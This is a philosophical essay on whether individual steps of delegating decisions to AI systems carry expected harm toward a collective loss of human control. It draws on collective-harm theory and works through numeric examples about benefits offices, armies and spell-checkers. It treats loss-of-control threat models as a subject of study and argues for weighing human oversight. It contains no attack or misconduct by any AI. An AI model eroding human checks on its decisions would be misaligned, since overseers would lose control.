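Taking every chance seriously is also dangerous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability about 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile. But after 50,000 of them, the person has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of living for an unimaginably long time, and dies that night.

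Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about gambles with very small chances must have one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, it is right to give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vast enough. Under a *timid* theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Maximising expected value is reckless unless there is a limit to how good outcomes can be. A similar choice arises for harms. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a person who minimises expected harm would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering that lasts sufficiently longer.

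The triggering argument becomes vulnerable to this worry when people count every life that a catastrophe might prevent in the distant future. Suppose there could be 10³⁰ such lives, and an office's staff think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that installing a spam filter will trigger a loss of control. The expected loss from installing it would be 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. But there might also be a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that not installing it leads to catastrophe, perhaps because somebody misses an urgent warning. The decision would depend on which of these fanciful chances is larger, which nobody can know.

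The 1 in 10 million chance in the earlier example is different because it is one part of a 10 percent risk. Someone who does not base her decisions on far-fetched chances can still take her share of a substantial risk seriously. Kosonen makes a similar point about an asteroid heading for Earth. People have many cheap defences against it, and each is very unlikely to work, but launching them all would almost certainly succeed. If everyone ignored small chances, nobody would launch any of them. Kosonen therefore suggests that it may be right to consider the chance that the group makes a difference.

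A commenter on the summary asks why someone who cares only about the effects of her own choices should consider the group's chances, which she cannot control. This is a fair objection to combining a cutoff with a special rule for groups. But someone who counts expected harm needs no such rule, because she already includes her own small chance of causing it.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to dismiss small chances in arguments about the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer reactors. But he calls it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion, and he concludes that every view about tiny chances of vast outcomes is controversial. A defender of the triggering argument can avoid much of this controversy by counting only people now alive and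 using probabilities supported by some evidence.

### From the whole to the part

The other defence of a step is that it does good. An AI system may shorten a wait for treatment or free a nurse from paperwork, and these benefits are much more certain than the harm. If all the steps share the benefits and the risk equally, the formula for the average step implies that each is worth taking exactly when the whole sequence is.

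This limits what the triggering argument can establish. Kagan can conclude that each purchase of a chicken has a negative expected value because he assumes that all the purchases together do more harm than good. His argument is useful if people already agree with that and doubt only whether one purchase matters. With AI, people disagree about whether all the steps of delegation together do more harm than good. The triggering argument can be used to apply a judgment about the whole sequence to a single step, but that judgment needs a separate argument.

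For example, suppose that full delegation would give everyone now alive one extra year of healthy life. If the average person has 40 years left, this is worth as much as saving 200 million lives. A catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, so delegation is worth the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below 2.5 percent. If delegation takes 1,000 steps and the chance is 10 percent, the average step has an expected net loss of 600,000 lives. If the chance is 1 percent, the average step has an expected net gain of 120,000 lives. People need other evidence to judge whether 10 percent or 1 percent is closer to the truth, whether or not they accept the triggering argument.

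Nefsky has raised a related objection to relying on expected value. She imagines a thousand torturers who share one victim and who each get a back massage for taking part. Each adds a barely perceptible amount of pain at most, so it seems that each massage could outweigh the harm its recipient does. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell replies that if every massage outweighs its share of the pain, all the massages must outweigh all the pain, so it is incoherent to say that each torturer does more good than harm but the group does more harm than good. He also doubts that a brief massage outweighs even a tiny pain if that pain lasts for decades, and some people would give extra weight to the victim because he is so much worse off.

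Someone might still insist that no number of massages could justify severe pain. She would then have to reject adding up small benefits, and therefore reject the formula for delegation. She could say, for instance, that no amount of convenience would make up for people permanently losing control of their societies. The dispute is about which benefits can outweigh which harms, and knowing the size of one step's contribution does not settle it.

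People can also overestimate the total benefit by adding up each person's own gains. In Parfit's example of commuters, somebody who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each, a total of 33 minutes. If he saves ten minutes, commuters as a whole lose 23. Likewise, a company that automates its loan desk may gain £1 million in profit mainly by taking customers from a rival. That profit is a reason for the company to automate, but most of it is not a benefit to society that could be weighed against the risk of catastrophe.

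### Early steps and late steps

Conclusions about the whole process don't necessarily apply to each step if the steps have unequal shares of the benefits or the risk. People will probably automate some of the most useful tasks first, while the risk may be concentrated in later steps. The table gives an example with 1,000 steps and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. All values are in lives.

| Steps | Benefit per step | Expected harm per step | Net value per step | Net value of the group |
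|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 1 million | 100,000 | +900,000 | +450 million |
| 501 to 900 | 500,000 | 400,000 | +100,000 | +40 million |
| 901 to 1,000 | 200,000 | 5.9 million | −5.7 million | −570 million |

The whole sequence has a net value of −80 million lives, so the average step is not worth taking. But each of the first 900 steps is worth taking if people can then stop. If they do stop there, they gain 490 million lives.

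A sequence can also be beneficial overall even though some of its steps are harmful. If the first 500 steps did twice as much good, the whole sequence would have a net value of +420 million lives. Each of the last 100 steps would still do far more expected harm than good, so people couldn't justify them by pointing to the benefits of AI as a whole.

Whether people can stop therefore matters a great deal. If the first 900 steps make it harder to refuse the last 100, for example by making automated companies rich and politically powerful, the early steps are responsible for part of the later risk. In this example, the first 900 are worth taking only if the chance that the last 100 follow is below about 86 percent. Somebody who thinks competition makes the whole sequence almost inevitable once it has begun should count the later harm along with the early benefits.

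### Delegation that prevents other disasters

Delegation might also reduce the risk of other catastrophes. AI systems could detect a new virus before doctors do, or help design a vaccine in time. Suppose that all 1,000 steps together add a 10 percent chance of losing control but lower the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone from 4 percent to 1 percent. Ignoring any overlap between the two disasters, the steps add a net 560 million expected deaths, or 560,000 per step instead of 800,000. If delegation reduced the risk of other disasters that would kill everyone by more than 10 percentage points, it would save lives in expectation even without its everyday benefits.

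These gains are also likely to be unequal. An AI system that monitors hospital records for outbreaks might do a lot to prevent a pandemic, while one that writes advertisements would do almost nothing. If a health agency let an AI system close airports without waiting for an official, and this step carried the average 800,000 expected deaths, it would need to lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by 0.8 percentage points to offset them.

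The benefit of a step also depends on the alternatives. Kagan points out that an act's results can be called worse only in comparison with the results of something else the person could have done. The agency might get most of the same protection by having an official on call who must answer within an hour. The agency might be tempted to credit the removal of the official with all the system's benefits, but the step would then add only the benefit of saving up to an hour.

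People who want to reduce the risk can make a similar comparison. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that a person's reason to contribute to a shared effort should be stronger when the contribution can be expected to do more good. On this view, people have reason to spend more time organising unions or lobbying for better policies, and less time arguing with hostile strangers online. Somebody worried about delegation might likewise do more good by using AI to draft a proposal for a law that protects human oversight than by refusing to use AI.

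### Does the argument condemn every tool?

If a tiny chance of catastrophe counts against an act, the triggering argument seems to count against almost everything people do. Someone could invent a chain of events in which using a hammer or pocket calculator leads to a loss of human control. Hiller discusses a similar worry about the climate. Even breathing releases carbon dioxide, and he agrees with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that it would be absurd to think about climate change with every breath. He accepts that boiling water for tea carries a small expected harm, but thinks people may reasonably ignore it.

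The charge is fair against anyone who infers from the mere possibility of catastrophe that a step carries a significant expected harm. That harm depends on how much the step changes the probability of catastrophe. For every story in which using a hammer leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving it in the drawer does. Without evidence that favours one kind of story, there is no reason to think that using the hammer raises the risk.

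AI tools are a harder case because there is some reason to think that relying on them raises the risk. Suppose that an AI spell-checker saves somebody a minute, and count that generously as an extra minute of life. At 40 years to a life, a minute is about 1/21,000,000 of one. Using the spell-checker is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a catastrophe that costs 8 billion lives by less than about 1 in 170 quadrillion. If it carried an average share of the risk, it would not be worth using. Even in a sequence of a trillion steps, the average share is 0.0008 of a life, or about 12 days, which is far more than the minute saved.

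People can estimate the effect of all uses of AI spell-checkers together, even though nobody can directly judge whether one use adds a 1 in 170 quadrillion chance of catastrophe or ten times that. Ten trillion uses would save about 475,000 lifetimes of time, which is worth the risk if together they raise the chance of catastrophe by less than about 1 in 17,000. It is reasonable to think the increase is smaller than that, because people who forget how to spell can still vote, strike and replace their leaders.

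The estimate for a class of tools depends on what the class includes. If it is "all uses of AI", the benefits are much larger, but so is the risk, because the class includes automated armies and tax offices. A single estimate for spell-checkers and armies would overstate the danger of spell-checkers and understate that of armies. To answer the charge, a defender of the triggering argument has to separate the kinds of delegation that affect people's ability to steer their societies from those that barely do, and estimate the added risk for each.

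## Whether a step with expected harm is a harmful step

An official might accept that automating her benefits office carries 800,000 expected deaths and still say afterwards that it harmed nobody, because no catastrophe followed. Whether she is right depends on what "harmful" means.

### Four meanings of "harmful"

Kagan opens his paper with a clear case of a harmful act. A factory owner releases poisonous waste into a stream, and a girl downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he had not released the waste, so his act made the outcome worse. This can be called *actual harm*.

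People can also call an act harmful because it had expected harm, because it helped to cause a bad outcome without being pivotal, or because it belonged to a set of acts that together did harm. To see how these meanings differ, suppose that people permanently lose control at the five-hundredth step and that all steps count equally. They might stop after exactly 500 steps, or they might go on to 1,000.

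Suppose the officials again see a 10 percent chance of a threshold at 500, and think that every number of other steps from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Each step then carries 800,000 expected deaths.

| Meaning of "harmful" | Step 100 of 1,000 | Step 500 of 500 | Step 1,000 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made the outcome worse | No | Yes | No |
| It was expected to make the outcome worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
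| It helped to cause the loss without being pivotal | Yes | It was pivotal | No, people had already lost control |
| It belonged to a set of acts that together did harm | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

In the history with 500 steps, every step was pivotal, so each of the 500 officials did actual harm equal to the whole catastrophe. It makes no sense to add these harms up, because there was only one catastrophe.

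In the history with 1,000 steps, no step was pivotal. So a society can suffer a catastrophe even though each step that led to it at most made it happen slightly sooner.

This limits what the triggering argument can refute. An official who says that her step will not decide whether people lose control has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being right. The argument shows that she can't be certain, and that the remaining chance counts against the step. It refutes the claim that her step has no expected harm, provided the step might be pivotal. It doesn't settle whether she helped to cause the loss of control, or whether she belonged to a group that caused it.

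### Is a risk a harm if nothing happens?

If putting people at risk were itself a way of harming them, expected harm would always involve actual harm. Suppose the landlord skipped the yearly boiler check, but the boiler works perfectly all year and the tenant never finds out.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that a risk is not in itself a harm. One reason to think so is that the tenant's year went exactly as it would have if the boiler had been checked. Another is that the size of the risk depended on what people knew. An engineer who looked inside the boiler might have seen that it was sound, and it would be odd if her looking could undo a harm to the tenant.

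Claire Finkelstein, also a legal philosopher, has defended the opposite view, that people have an interest in not being exposed to risk and are harmed when others expose them to it. Most tenants would prefer a checked boiler at the same rent, but perhaps only because they don't want a fire. If the risk were a separate harm, a tenant who got burned would suffer two harms, the burn and the earlier chance of it, which seems to count the same thing twice.

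John Oberdiek objects to imposing a risk because it takes away safe options. Someone who hides traps in a field leaves a walker with fewer safe paths, even if she never steps on a trap. This idea fits delegation quite well. If the threshold is 500 and people have taken 199 steps, they can safely take another 300. After the next step, they can safely take only 299, which is a real change even if they never come close to losing control. However, losing one safe step out of 300 is a small loss if nobody wanted to take the others, and it is hardly comparable to 800,000 deaths.

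Another view is that imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful. Most people would say a drunk driver did something wrong even if he got home without hurting anyone. On this view, an official who recklessly automates an office may act wrongly even if the step does no harm. This seems the best account of most delegation steps, because it explains why the risk matters without claiming that somebody suffered from an event that never happened. A known risk can also cause actual harms of an ordinary kind, as when people lose sleep or spend money on protection.

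### Compared with what?

People may also disagree about which alternative to compare a step with. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, discusses an agent with 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99, which control how much a victim suffers. Button 0 causes no pain, and each higher number causes more. The agent presses 99, which leaves the victim slightly better off than if he had done nothing, but he could just as easily have pressed 0 and spared her all the pain.

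Norcross holds that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been under the "appropriate alternative", and that conversational context determines which alternative is appropriate. In almost any conversation about the buttons, the appropriate alternative would be button 0, so people can correctly say that the agent harmed the victim.

Norcross is replying to the philosopher Ben Eggleston, who would compare an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or had not been there. Norcross shows that these two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a bystander would have pressed button 0, but walked away when he saw the agent at the controls. Pressing 99 then left the victim better off than if the agent had done nothing, but much worse off than if the agent had not been there.

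Suppose a minister faces a similar choice. On 1 January, her ministry's software will start deciding on benefits without any human check unless she changes the setting. She chooses to have an official approve each decision without reading it, although a proper review would cost no more. Her choice may be slightly safer than doing nothing, but it is riskier than a proper review. On Norcross's account, she could truthfully tell colleagues who compare her decision with the automatic start that it did no harm, and a critic who compares it with a proper review could truthfully say that it did. AI developers can similarly choose the baseline against which they measure a model's marginal risk.

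Norcross concludes that harm has no fundamental role in morality. Once people know that pressing 99 was the second-worst thing the agent could do, it makes no moral difference whether they call it a harm or a benefit. Similarly, the minister can choose well if she knows each setting's risk and cost, whether or not anyone calls her choice harmful. But anyone who tells her that her step has an expected harm of 800,000 deaths should say which setting they are comparing it with.

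### What people do together

Step 100 of 1,000 was not pivotal, but it seems more closely connected to the catastrophe than an act unrelated to AI. Parfit's group explanation would cover this step because, like each harmless torturer's act, it is one of a set of acts that together did harm.

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks which acts belong to the set that together causes harm. A torturer whose turn of the dial makes no difference can say that his turn is therefore not part of what harms the victim. Parfit proposed further principles for deciding which acts belong, but later admitted that they exclude the acts he wanted to include.

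Suppose people take 1,000 steps and lose control once they have taken 500. To keep control, they would have had to leave out 501 steps, and any 501 would have been enough. Every step therefore belongs to many sets that together made the difference, but no step belongs to all of them. Step 1,000 belongs to as many of these sets as step 100, although people had already lost control when they took it. If people had stopped after 200 steps, those steps would have done no harm together, so none would be harmful in this sense, however reckless it was.

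Christopher Kutz offers a stricter test, which Nefsky also discusses. He argues that people act together if each intends to do a part in a joint project, and that each is then accountable for the result. He imagines two friends at a picnic, one of whom ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, although she did nothing wrong.

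Engineers at a company that builds machines to replace soldiers have a joint project of this kind. A lender that automates its loan desk and a ministry that automates its benefits office don't share one, just as drivers have no joint project of warming the climate. Under Kutz's test, people can therefore be answerable for what their own organisation does, but not for what a whole society does without planning it. As the picnic shows, people can also be answerable without having acted wrongly.

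A looser test, from the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren, counts anyone who adds to whatever causes the outcome. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects with a story about two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, with or without the quarter. Her quarter would add to the money in the machine, but the third person has little reason to put it in, because it is certain to be useless. If she had a dollar, the total would be $16, enough for a fourth bar, and she would have a strong reason to contribute.

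### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without being pivotal, as long as it is not superfluous. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023), a critique of this proposal, sets out its two conditions. When the person acts, it must be possible that the outcome will occur at least partly because enough people act in this way, and also possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because too few do.

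Asker illustrates the second condition with passengers who use buckets to bail water out of a leaking ship. Infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers don't remove enough water. If they do remove enough, each bucketful is part of what causes the ship to stay afloat, but none of them helps, because the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway.

This account fits how many people think about voting. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, suggests that voters often see their vote as real progress towards their candidate's victory, even though they don't expect it to decide the election. Nye and colleagues note that a voter might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but a 50 percent chance of helping the better candidate to win if that candidate has an even chance of winning.

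Applied to harm, the account implies that step 100 of 1,000 helped to cause the loss of control, because it was still uncertain whether enough steps would follow. Step 1,000 didn't help, because people had already lost control for good. If people had stopped after 200 steps and kept control, none of those steps would have helped to cause a loss. But each step could have helped, and for Nefsky that possibility is enough to give people a reason not to take it. Someone who holds this view can therefore reject the no-harm claim for many steps that were never pivotal.

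Nefsky thinks people should avoid driving and flying enough of the time to help limit climate change, but that a single drive on a sunny Sunday is usually not wrong. A government with a similar duty would have to keep human judgement in enough of its decisions over the years, and one automated office would not prove that it had failed. This rule may be sensible for small steps that resemble each other, but it would be a poor one for armies, because automating an army even once may be going too far.

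In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account depends too much on whether other people act. He adapts Parfit's example in which thousands of donors can each add a pint of water to a cart for thirsty travellers. Suppose that machines replace all the donors but one, and that each machine is as likely to add a pint as the donor it replaced. The remaining donor's pint would do as much as before. But machines don't perform acts, so if the travellers go thirsty, it can't be because too few others acted. Nefsky's account therefore seems to give the donor no reason to add her pint.

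One could widen the condition to include water from machines. Fanciullo then imagines a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding the donor's pint seems pointless, since it would be unnoticeable among 9,999 others and useless alone, but on the widened account she would still have a reason to add it. He admits that these cases rest on intuition and do not conclusively refute Nefsky.

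Similar cases could arise with AI. Some offices come to rely on an AI system that nobody there chose, because a supplier's update switches it on. It would be strange if an official's step helped to cause a loss of control when other offices had chosen their systems, but not when updates had installed them.

### Making a harm more secure

In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) base their account on how easily the outcome could have been different. In one of their cases, three people keep boats on a lake whose ecosystem will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint. All three use it. None of them could have saved the lake alone, because the other two boats were enough to ruin it. Two owners would have had to choose differently to save the lake. If one had used a safer paint, only one more would have had to. Each owner therefore made the collapse *more secure*.

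On this account, people have a reason not to act in a way that makes a bad outcome more secure. Gunnemyr and Touborg measure security by the distance between the actual situation and the nearest one in which the outcome is different. They usually consider only the choices open to people at the time.

They support this with a principle about groups. If people bring about a worse outcome than they could have achieved together, at least one of them must have failed to do what she had reason to do. The three boat owners are in the same position, so each must have had a reason to use the safer paint. The principle is attractive, but some philosophers think that people can end up with a bad outcome merely by failing to coordinate, without any of them having done wrong.

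Suppose control is lost if at least 500 officials delegate, and 1,000 officials all delegate at the same moment. Keeping control would have required 501 of them to refuse. If one had refused, only 500 more refusals would have been needed, so each official made the loss harder to prevent. If they decide one after another, the last official to delegate doesn't make the loss harder to prevent, because by then no remaining choice can prevent it.

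An early step brings a loss of control closer even if the loss never happens. If people stop after 200 steps and a loss of control would have taken 300 more, it would have taken 301 more without the last step. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, concludes that it is false that such acts make no difference, because they bring the outcome closer. This is a good reply to someone who says there is no point in refusing to take a step. But it doesn't show that the step did actual harm, since nobody is worse off merely because a catastrophe that never happened was one step closer.

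The security account has one advantage over the triggering argument, which is that it does not need each step to have some chance of changing the outcome. Even if there is no fact about which step ends human control, a step could still make the loss more secure. For that reason, *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* relies on the security account, and argues that people can have a reason to refrain from an act even if it does not affect the probability of harm in any straightforward way.

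But in an exchange described on PhilPeople, a website that lists philosophers' work, Frank Hindriks objects that a principle based on security gives the wrong answer when people are firmly unwilling to act in a certain way. For example, if two of the boat owners will use toxic paint whatever happens, it is hard to see why the third should pay more for the safer kind. A company whose rivals are certain to automate is in the same position. Its own step may have no expected harm, but there can still be a reason against it on the security account.

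### How strong these reasons are

A reason against a step is of little help to an official unless she knows how strong it is. Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside the question of strength. Nye and colleagues argue that a reason's strength must depend on expected benefit, even in accounts that do not require an act to be pivotal.

In one of their cases, two people have been poisoned. One needs a single dose of the antidote to survive, and the other needs two. Two rescuers have just fired one-dose darts, one at each victim, and a third rescuer has one dart left. She should obviously fire at the victim who needs two doses, because a second dose for the other might make his survival more secure but would save nobody.

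Their main case against Nefsky concerns a worker who wants to help organise a union and must choose between two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers. Three workers there will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 percent chance, and none will otherwise. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has a 50 percent chance of persuading three others to join her.

On the day shift, she would certainly make no difference, because there will be either enough organisers without her or far too few with her. On the night shift, she has a 50 percent chance of being the fourth organiser. But each shift has a 50 percent chance of success, and if it succeeds she will be one of four organisers. Nye and colleagues therefore argue that, as they interpret it, Nefsky's account gives her no reason to prefer the night shift, although she should plainly choose it.

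They suggest keeping the idea of helping, but measuring how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference. This also deals with Asker's problem of which acts count as the same kind. If running a spell-checker and automating an army both count as "delegating to AI", each could help bring about a loss of control. But if the strength of a reason depends on expected harm, the reason against running the spell-checker may be so weak that saving a minute outweighs it.

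Suppose a legislator has time to defend only one of two human checks. One is an official's review of automated benefit decisions. If it were removed, courts and an ombudsman could still review those decisions. The other is an officer's veto over armed drones, which no other check backs up. Removing either check could help cause a loss of control or make one harder to reverse. She should defend the veto, because its removal is much more likely to determine whether either of those happens.

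The darts and shifts examples show how to choose between two ways of helping. They do not prove that there is no reason for or against an act that has no chance of making a difference, and Nye and colleagues allow that there may be weak ones. They add that in practice nobody can be certain that an outcome is already settled. A supplier who is almost sure that a competitor would take a contract therefore still has some reason to refuse it. But if Nye and colleagues are right, helping to cause the loss, or making it more secure, adds little to that reason.
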